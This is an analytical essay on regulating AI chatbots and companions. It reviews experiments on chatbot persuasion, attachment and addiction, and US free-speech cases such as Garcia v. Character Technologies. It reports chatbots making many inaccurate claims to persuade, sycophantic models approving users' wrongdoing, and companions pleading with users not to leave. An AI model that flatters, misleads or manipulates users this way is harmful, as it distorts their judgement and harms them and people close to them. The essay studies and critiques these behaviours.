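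ITIF accepts more regulation than its talk of panic suggests. Ambrose sees "a clear need" for effective rules on children's safety and recommends requiring chatbots to disclose paid content, which would address hidden sponsorship. Another recommendation, to discourage the misuse of fictional characters popular with children, is close to the old rule against host selling. Ambrose also wants clear standards for AI that provides licensed professional services, and praises a Senate bill that would let parents switch off rewards and notifications.

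But Ambrose rejects time limits, warning labels and what the report calls the "addiction" narrative, and tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Yet in 2025 ITIF itself had warned that sycophantic companions could create unhealthy attachments. Neither Huntington nor ITIF offers much of a rule for an adult's ordinary conversations with a warm, flattering companion that has no sponsor and doesn't claim to be a therapist.

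## How strongly do chatbots persuade people and bind them?

Much of the debate over regulating chatbots concerns how strongly they affect people. The evidence on persuasion is now extensive, with more than 100,000 adults in the experiments below. Attachment takes weeks or months to form, so experiments on it are fewer and harder to interpret.

### A conversation about politics

In most persuasion experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then chat with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again afterwards. A control group chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points can therefore come from many people each moving a little, and doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

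The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it beforehand. A 200-word message by the same model also moved opinions, but a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

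Opinions about famous politicians moved less. In a *Nature* paper published at the same time, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The American shifts were probably smaller because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

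About one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, and roughly one in ten did in Canada and Poland, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

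*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, including debaters and canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study.

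| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 13 |

The chatbots won mainly because they could write so much so quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. The contest was also between strangers typing to each other, which suits a chatbot, so we can't infer from it how a chatbot would compare with a canvasser on the doorstep or an old friend.

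Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Repeated conversations might make the effect last longer, but these experiments did not test talking to the same persuasive chatbot every day.

### More claims, fewer of them true

In the *Science* study, training affected a chatbot's persuasiveness more than computing power or personal information about the user did. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently, differed by 3.5 points in their effect. Increasing a model's computing power tenfold added 1.6 points. Many people worry about chatbots that tailor their arguments to each user, but giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point.

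Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. For each answer, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, similar to the effect of one version of GPT-4o. A law that covered only the largest models would miss systems like this one, which somebody could run without any big company's help.

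The chatbots' instructions also mattered. Chatbots told to present facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those simply told to persuade. Across the conditions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

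The extra claims were often wrong. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but telling the newer version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Lying itself did not seem to help, since telling one model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

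In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of what the persuader said was inaccurate. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, and even a careful person could not have checked more than a few of them in that time.

### Signing and giving

People who change their opinion don't always change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

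The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best approaches for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for producing signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who did. The chatbots apparently got many sympathisers to do something they had not got round to doing. This is a milder influence than changing their minds, though a campaign or a shop might value it more.

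A chatbot also persuaded people to give money to charity. In the experiment with professional canvassers, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When participants could donate again four and a half months later, neither the conversation with the AI nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect.

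These were small decisions, and they are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could get somebody to refuse a vaccine or empty a savings account. But they show that a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot sells things should measure sales, because a survey of opinions could misidentify which sales technique works.

### Advertising, and people who are not paid to listen

Political advertising usually has much smaller effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments, and reported in 2020 that the average advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

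Direct comparisons between chatbots and other forms of persuasion have given less consistent results. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned Americans either to talk to the chatbot Claude about university fees for undocumented immigrants or to watch a three-minute video of a teacher discussing the same policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer version of Claude was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with later models, which were more persuasive than the advertisements.

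The 13-point effect of the teacher's video suggests that opinions on some policies are easy to change by any method. So a ten-point shift on an issue people rarely think about isn't evidence of unusual persuasive power.

Nearly all of these participants took part for money, and they had agreed to give their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to find out how many people would otherwise talk to a political chatbot. They spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. In a second campaign, they offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, fewer than one in 100 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

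From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 on chatbots for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 on video advertisements. This estimate strongly favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, but that a video would keep only 1% of its effect. The median expert the researchers consulted expected a video to keep 14%. At that rate, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, much less than by chatbot.

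Outsiders have to recruit an audience, but a chatbot company already has millions of users who ask its product about politics, health and what to buy. If the company secretly instructed the chatbot to favour one side, it could influence them over many conversations without paying to reach them. The experiments probably overstate what a political campaign could do with a chatbot next year, and they provide rather little evidence about what the owner of a popular assistant could do.

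### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of attachment, reported in March 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

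None of these assignments had a large effect. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed a little better than text at first, but the advantage faded among people who used ChatGPT a lot. The clearest pattern was that participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it.

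In a companion study of ordinary use, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Such signs were rare in most people's conversations but common among a small group of heavy users. Emotional engagement isn't in itself harmful, so the study shows where to look for harm but doesn't establish how many people suffer it.

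### Why heavy users might be lonelier

The trial randomly assigned participants to different ways of using ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum. The result about time is therefore only a correlation, although newspapers reported the trial as evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

A correlation like this could appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. A widower with empty evenings has more time for a chatbot than a mother of three, so he will probably use it more. The correlation could also appear if the chatbot made him feel better, just as people who take the most painkillers tend to be in the most pain. An event such as a divorce or a move to a new city can also both make someone lonely and give them more time to use a chatbot.

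Following people over time helps only a little in determining whether chatbots make people lonely. Chatbot use can rise before reported loneliness does even when it isn't the cause. For example, someone who senses that their marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot well before they report being lonely in a survey.

Random assignment deals with these problems if researchers randomise the factor whose effect they want to measure. Knox and colleagues define a harmful companion as one that leaves people worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A legislature considering a ban needs the first comparison, while one considering a design rule needs the second. The OpenAI and MIT trial can't provide the first because every participant used ChatGPT.

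Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues made the second comparison in experiments, some lasting a month, with more than 3,500 people. They adjusted a language model's inner workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to act like a friend with feelings of its own. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed to participants most and produced the most attachment. Participants showed signs of lasting attachment, but a month of conversations brought no detectable improvement in their psychological or social health.

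The result makes it harder to regulate how warm a companion may be. If a companion is already so affectionate that it puts people off, an order to tone it down could make it more attractive. A regulator would have to know where a product sits on the curve before telling its maker whether to raise or lower its warmth.

Researchers could pay a randomly chosen group of existing users to stop. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook before the American elections of 2018. People who stayed off it for four weeks spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly higher wellbeing. A similar trial with companion apps would show whether regular users were better or worse off without them, though it would have to let anyone who became badly distressed drop out.

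### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion for about 15 minutes did so roughly as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long experiment, the companion continued to reduce people's loneliness from day to day.

In a two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia, about 300 first-year students either texted a fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a brief diary entry. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot reduced it little more than the diary did. A chatbot may do some good for people who would otherwise have spent the time alone, but it may leave people worse off if it replaces time they could have spent getting to know someone.

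The clearest benefit comes from therapy. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians had helped to design. They gave it to about half of 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than on the waiting list. But patients on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look more effective than it is. Staff also watched the Therabot conversations for danger, whereas Character.AI's "Psychologist" had neither staff monitoring nor a clinical design.

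Feeling better right after a conversation doesn't show whether the habit is good for someone. A drink also relieves tension within the hour, and a slot machine takes people's minds off their troubles. Supporters of the gambling and drug models would expect this relief, because it is why people come back. Judging the habit requires knowing how the same people are doing a year later, but the longest of these trials lasted about a month.

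### Flattery

Flattery has measurable effects after a single conversation. In *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading language models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. They often approved even when the user described deceiving somebody or breaking the law. One set of the tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers other members had agreed were at fault, but the models sided with the writer about half the time.

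Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

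The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, and a stubborn mood may pass in a day or two. But the researchers chose who got the flattery, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference, an important advantage over the correlations between heavy use and loneliness.

The findings also weaken the argument that competition will fix the problem. Users disliked the clinging goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested, so companies have some reason to remove them. But users liked the flattery and took it for good advice, so companies have less reason to remove that. Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the chatbot, such as the sister who doesn't get an apology, and rules that protect only the customer leave her out.

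### Signs of addiction on Reddit

People who have become very attached to an AI companion often describe the experience online. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and an AI companion. They sorted these by the companion's role and looked for the six signs of behavioural addiction in a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The third column below gives an ordinary experience that might look similar in a short post.

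| Sign | What the researchers looked for | A similar ordinary experience |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The companion dominates daily thoughts and behaviour | A new romance |
| Mood modification | The user turns to it to manage emotions | Ringing a friend after a bad day |
| Tolerance | Use increases over time, with growing attachment | Getting to know someone |
| Withdrawal | Anxiety when the user cuts down or loses access | Missing someone |
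| Conflict | Harm to offline relationships or personal goals | Less time for old friends after taking up a hobby |
| Relapse | Repeated failures to stop | Abandoning a New Year's resolution |

Companions acting as romantic partners were often linked to mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%), but disruption to the user's life was more common with companions acting as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). This is surprising, and possibly important, because lawmakers have worried mainly about virtual girlfriends and boyfriends. But it could also arise because people whose lives are already in disorder are more likely to want a coach.

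The posts can't show how common any of this is. People who are content with their companion have little reason to write about it, and one unhappy person may post many times. About 62% of the posts came from a single forum for Replika users. From the Character.AI forum, the researchers took only posts that other members had rated highly, which probably favours dramatic stories. They also inferred the signs of addiction from the posts, and no clinician examined anyone.

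The posts are still useful evidence that some people try to stop and can't. One person wrote that they felt anxious when away from their AI boyfriend and bad when talking to him because he was fake. A survey of only hours of use would miss this.

Technical researchers have paid little attention to how chatbots persuade and bind people. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The search left out psychology journals, where much of the relevant work appears, but it suggests that few of the people who build these systems study what makes them hard to stop using.

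### How doctors diagnose addiction

Psychiatrists are stricter than the Reddit study about what counts as addiction. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of gambling disorder, including betting increasing amounts for the same excitement, failing repeatedly to cut down, lying about gambling, and returning another day to win back losses. To be diagnosed, a person must have at least four symptoms within 12 months, and the gambling must cause serious distress or impair their life. The clinician must also check that a manic episode doesn't better explain the gambling.

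For drugs and alcohol, the manual lists 11 symptoms. A diagnosis requires two, and more symptoms mean a more severe disorder. Some symptoms are physical. A person who has drunk heavily for years may shake or have seizures after stopping, and a doctor can observe this without relying on the patient's account. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, groups the features of drug dependence into loss of control over use, the growing priority of the drug over other activities, and physical signs such as tolerance and withdrawal. A diagnosis normally requires two of these three.

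People could develop a chatbot disorder even though no drug is involved. ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder, in which people lose control over playing and continue despite serious consequences. Chatbot use has not been studied enough to support a similar diagnosis. Clinicians would need agreed criteria, evidence that different clinicians reach the same diagnosis, and follow-up studies showing that the condition persists and is distinct from depression and loneliness.

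Borrowing criteria from gambling could also produce many false alarms. In a 2007 study of online gamers, John Charlton and Ian Danforth found that some supposed symptoms of addiction, such as thinking about the game a lot, mainly indicated enthusiasm. Conflict with the rest of life and failed attempts to stop were better signs of addiction. By that standard, a user who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls a companion app is more worrying than one who talks to it for two hours every evening but still sees friends, who may be fine.

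The same criteria could miss the sense of duty that users can feel toward a companion. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Replika users feel guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion if they delete it or leave it idle, and feel obliged to look after its supposed needs. Gamblers don't keep playing for the slot machine's sake, so a questionnaire adapted from gambling would ask whether a user craves the companion, but probably not whether the user stays out of duty.

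### What is missing for minors

Lawmakers have acted mainly to protect children, but all the randomised trials of persuasion and attachment described above tested adults. A review board would be reluctant to approve a trial that gave lonely 13-year-olds an AI companion for a month to test whether it harmed them.

Researchers have therefore used gentler methods. In a 2025 experiment, Pilyoung Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of adolescents and parents two versions of a chatbot's conversation with a teenager. In one version the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was a machine. Most of the adolescents, who were 11 to 15 years old, preferred the friendly version. On average, they had poorer relationships with family and friends than the rest, and more stress and anxiety. The study shows which adolescents find such a chatbot appealing, but reading a transcript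 is very different from using a companion chatbot regularly.

Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and described relying too much on Character.AI. Many had started using it for comfort or entertainment, and some wrote of lost sleep, falling grades and failed attempts to quit. These are the more serious signs of addiction, and the accounts are a good reason to investigate. But they come from teenagers who had already decided they had a problem, so legislators can't use them to estimate how many users are affected.

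A safer trial would start with teenagers who already use companion chatbots and give a random half of them a version with less flattery and no pleas to stay, so nobody would receive a riskier product than before. Companies often run experiments like this on their own products, but they usually measure whether people come back.

### Which reasons for intervening have support

The persuasion experiments most strongly support the fifth reason for regulating, that buyers can't judge the risk for themselves. People can read every claim a chatbot makes, but they don't notice when more of the claims are false. The flattery experiments support the same reason, because people mistook agreement for good advice. There is less support for the idea that chatbots persuade through concealment, since they changed people's minds after disclosing that they were chatbots. The objection to secret sponsors doesn't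 depend on whether concealment makes chatbots more persuasive.

People's accounts of trying and failing to stop are credible, and the experiment on goodbyes shows that design can prolong a conversation. This evidence on compulsion is enough to treat some features as a cause of unwanted use, but not yet enough to call companion chatbots addictive in the sense that doctors use for gambling or alcohol.

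The evidence on health is mixed. A carefully designed therapy chatbot helped people with depression, while a month with a relationship-seeking model did not measurably improve people's wellbeing. Trials of this size could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. The suicides that led to lawsuits are a reason to investigate individual products.

Legislatures have relied most on young people's immaturity as a reason to regulate, but it is the reason with the least direct evidence from chatbots. Lawmakers are mostly reasoning from research on television advertising and adolescent development. They may well be right, and trials with children are lacking partly because the danger is taken seriously.

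## Is a chatbot's talk protected speech or product design?

An American court could uphold or strike down a chatbot law on the same evidence about minors, depending on whether it sees the law as regulating a product or speech. When a state regulates a product, such as a pill or a slot machine, a court normally asks only whether the rule is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and leaves disputed evidence to the legislature. When a state restricts speech because of its message, the First Amendment requires the state to prove that the restriction is justified. There is little direct evidence from minors, so the choice of test may well decide the outcome.

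The older regimes mostly avoided this problem because drugs and gambling machines are products, and advertising and broadcasting are easier to regulate than conversation, which American courts protect the most. The courts protect advertising less than other speech, and they have let the government control licensed broadcasters in ways it could not control a newspaper.

### Three tests and one sentence

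Suppose a state bans companion chatbots from telling a 15-year-old "I missed you."

Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that picks out speech by its subject or message. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means no milder measure would do. This looks like the right test for the ban, because an inspector can tell a lawful reply from an unlawful one only by reading it. Courts accept that children's wellbeing is a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that such messages harm 15-year-olds and that a switch for parents wouldn't be enough, and it would probably lose.

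*Intermediate scrutiny* applies to laws that affect speech for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a limit on concert volume. The law must serve an important state interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. To get this easier test, the state would have to argue that it objects to how the chatbot draws the user back, whatever words it uses. That argument is strained when the law forbids particular words. A rule that bars a companion chatbot from messaging a minor until the minor writes first would fit the test much better, and would stop many of the same messages.

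The *commercial-speech test*, which comes from a 1980 case about an electricity company's advertising, covers speech that proposes a sale. A state can ban such speech outright if it is misleading. To restrict it otherwise, the state needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves that interest without going further than necessary. A chatbot message of "I missed you" doesn't propose a sale, but adding "and our next chapter costs 200 units" turns it into a sales pitch, which a court might call misleading because nobody has shown that software can miss anyone. Outside commerce, the government can't punish speech just because it is false. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor.

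### Video games, age checks and talk therapy

The closest precedent on minors and interactive products is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed" (quoted in MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*).

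California had argued that games differ from books because the player takes part. The Court answered that choose-your-own-adventure books had let readers decide the plot since at least 1969. It also found the psychological research unpersuasive because it showed correlations and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The Court held that uncertain evidence counted against the state. The decision is a strong precedent for chatbot companies. A state would reply that it objects to the relationship a companion chatbot forms with a child, not to any idea, and that no game in 2011 composed its dialogue for one particular player. It is unclear whether these differences matter under the Court's reasoning.

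In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court was more lenient about age checks. It voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires them on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. States may already keep such material from minors, so the majority regarded the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The ruling helps laws that keep children away from sexual chatbots. It helps much less with laws that keep them away from merely affectionate companions, because minors have a right to hear most speech that isn't obscene for them.

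The most recent of the three rulings, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), concerns talk therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado whose therapy consists only of talking, challenged a state law against trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the law as regulating professional conduct, but eight of the nine justices disagreed. The justices held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles support a client's gender transition but not help a client resist it, and that the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court sent the case back to them and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

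The majority called the question "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, 2026, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*), but parts of its reasoning apply more broadly. Colorado couldn't turn talk into conduct by calling it a "treatment", and a legislature presumably can't do so by calling a chatbot's talk a "design feature". A chatbot law might even discriminate by viewpoint. If it lets a chatbot say that it has no feelings but not that it has them, the state has taken a side on a question that some philosophers regard as open.

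*Chiles* also suggests that a lawsuit by an injured user would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a list of things a chatbot may not say. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits. The Court rejected the comparison because a malpractice claim requires exact proof that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves "breathing room" for speech, while Colorado threatened fines and the loss of a licence merely for expressing a view. Licensing is also riskier than allowing such lawsuits, since the Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications and have not dictated a professional's point of view.

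Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision could undermine states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her son Sewell had died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired some of its engineers.

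The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. They had many precedents, including a 1988 decision in which a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide. The defendants compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

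In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

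The law professor Eric Goldman thinks most of this is wrong. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that words strung together are the literal definition of speech, so a court can reasonably ask only who is speaking. He blames some of the confusion on the defence, which seems to have relied on the users' right to listen and avoided saying whether the company was the speaker. The defence therefore had to argue for a boy's right to receive messages to which he was allegedly addicted.

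Who is speaking is a harder question than Goldman suggests. In a 2024 case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI work out for itself what to remove. A companion's persona seems easy to classify as such a choice, because somebody wrote it. A flattering reply that emerged from training, and that no employee wanted or foresaw, is much further from anyone's choice, but a court might still protect it for the reader's sake.

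Garcia's case will not answer this question. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) records that Google and Character.AI settled it, as Reuters reported in January 2026. In her order, the best-known American decision on whether a chatbot's talk is speech, Conway declined to decide the question yet. The order binds no other judge. She issued it before either side had presented evidence, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, and she could have changed her mind later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page from FIRE, a free-speech group that opposed the ruling, notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal at that stage.

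Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, companies won't be immune from liability. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for pressing her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. The state's highest court held that the First Amendment did not protect her because her words were integral to a crime. A chatbot that urges one identifiable person towards suicide is more like Carter than like a song, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would still have to show that the company was at fault.

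### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The design argument has done best in cases about social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million.

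Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on features such as autoplay. Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, and in June she refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July.

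A jury decides what happened to one plaintiff. Its verdict binds nobody outside the case and doesn't determine what the Constitution protects. Kuhl's legal rulings matter more because they let the jury hear the claim, but other trial judges are free to disagree with them until an appeals court settles the question for the courts below it.

Companies have been settling other cases before they get that far. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to end a trial over claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026). In the autumn it settled with a teenager during another trial, and Snap did the same with two teenagers a few days later (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*). The size of Meta's payment suggests it thought the design theory had some chance of succeeding,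 though it may have paid partly to avoid bad publicity, and a settlement sets no precedent.

The verdict is also weaker support for rules on chatbots than it appears. A jury can judge autoplay separately from the videos, because other people made them, but it can't judge a companion chatbot's plea to stay without considering what the chatbot says. Section 230 may give a chatbot company little protection, though, because the company's own software composes the replies, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. That makes the First Amendment the more important defence.

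### When the design consists of words

Bernstein holds that the features of AI companions worth regulating, including sycophancy and humanlike behaviour, are "functional rather than expressive". Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which Bernstein thinks public health rules can readily satisfy. Bernstein draws on the law professor Matthew Lawrence for this point, and on Brett Frischmann and Peter Ormerod for the claim that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment gives companies blanket protection when a defective design causes harm regardless of content.

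The sensible idea behind this is that a sentence can have a practical effect as well as express something. PolyBuzz's software repeatedly produces pleas to stay for thousands of people it has little information about. The pleas work a bit like a turnstile that sticks on the way out, keeping some of those people in the app.

However, Bernstein overstates how far the courts have gone. For the claim that courts "so far have declined to treat AI companion output as protected speech", Bernstein cites only the Garcia case, where the judge left the question open.

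Goldman replies that the line between an app's defects and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He quotes an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which the court dismissed "addictive" as another word for engaging and wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". He also argued that a missing age check can't be a defect, because the government may not require one. The Supreme Court decided *Paxton* about a month later, so that argument no longer works for sexual material.

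Goldman is right about some features and wrong about others. One rough test for telling them apart is whether an inspector could find the problem without reading what the chatbot wrote.

| Feature | Could an inspector find it without reading replies? |
|---|---|
| No age check | Yes |
| Unprompted messages at night | Yes, from the times |
| Affection sold in random packages | Yes, from the payment system |
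| Memory of earlier sessions | Yes, from the software |
| Training a model to lengthen conversations | Mostly, from the training records |
| Flattery | No |
| Claims to have feelings | No |
| A plea to stay after a goodbye | No |

A state can probably defend rules on the features near the top as product regulation. Rules on those at the bottom are harder to defend because these features consist of words, and an inspector would still have to identify them by what the chatbot says, even if the law called them functional. Unfortunately, the best experimental evidence concerns flattery and pleas to stay, which belong to this second group. Researchers have hardly tested, in chatbots, the features that are easiest to regulate lawfully.

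A rule against rewarding a model during training for keeping people talking would not forbid any particular sentence, but it would probably reduce replies that pressure users to stay. A company could object that newspapers also choose their words to keep readers, and that no state could forbid them to do so. I don't know of a court that has ruled on this objection for a language model's training, and one could accept or reject it.

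### How the state laws might fare

NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta, Google and other technology companies, has challenged many state laws on social media. The results give some idea of how courts might treat the chatbot laws.

Courts disagree about whether design rules restrict speech. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against algorithms or design features that could cause a user to attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted. The judge wrote that the provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. But the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has mostly refused to block California's limits on addictive feeds for minors. It found that NetChoice had not shown that algorithmic feeds are expressive, according to Bloomberg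 Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. The same court did block a rule that hid the number of "likes" on a post, because the count conveys information. By that reasoning, a chatbot's message such as "I missed you" is almost certainly speech too.

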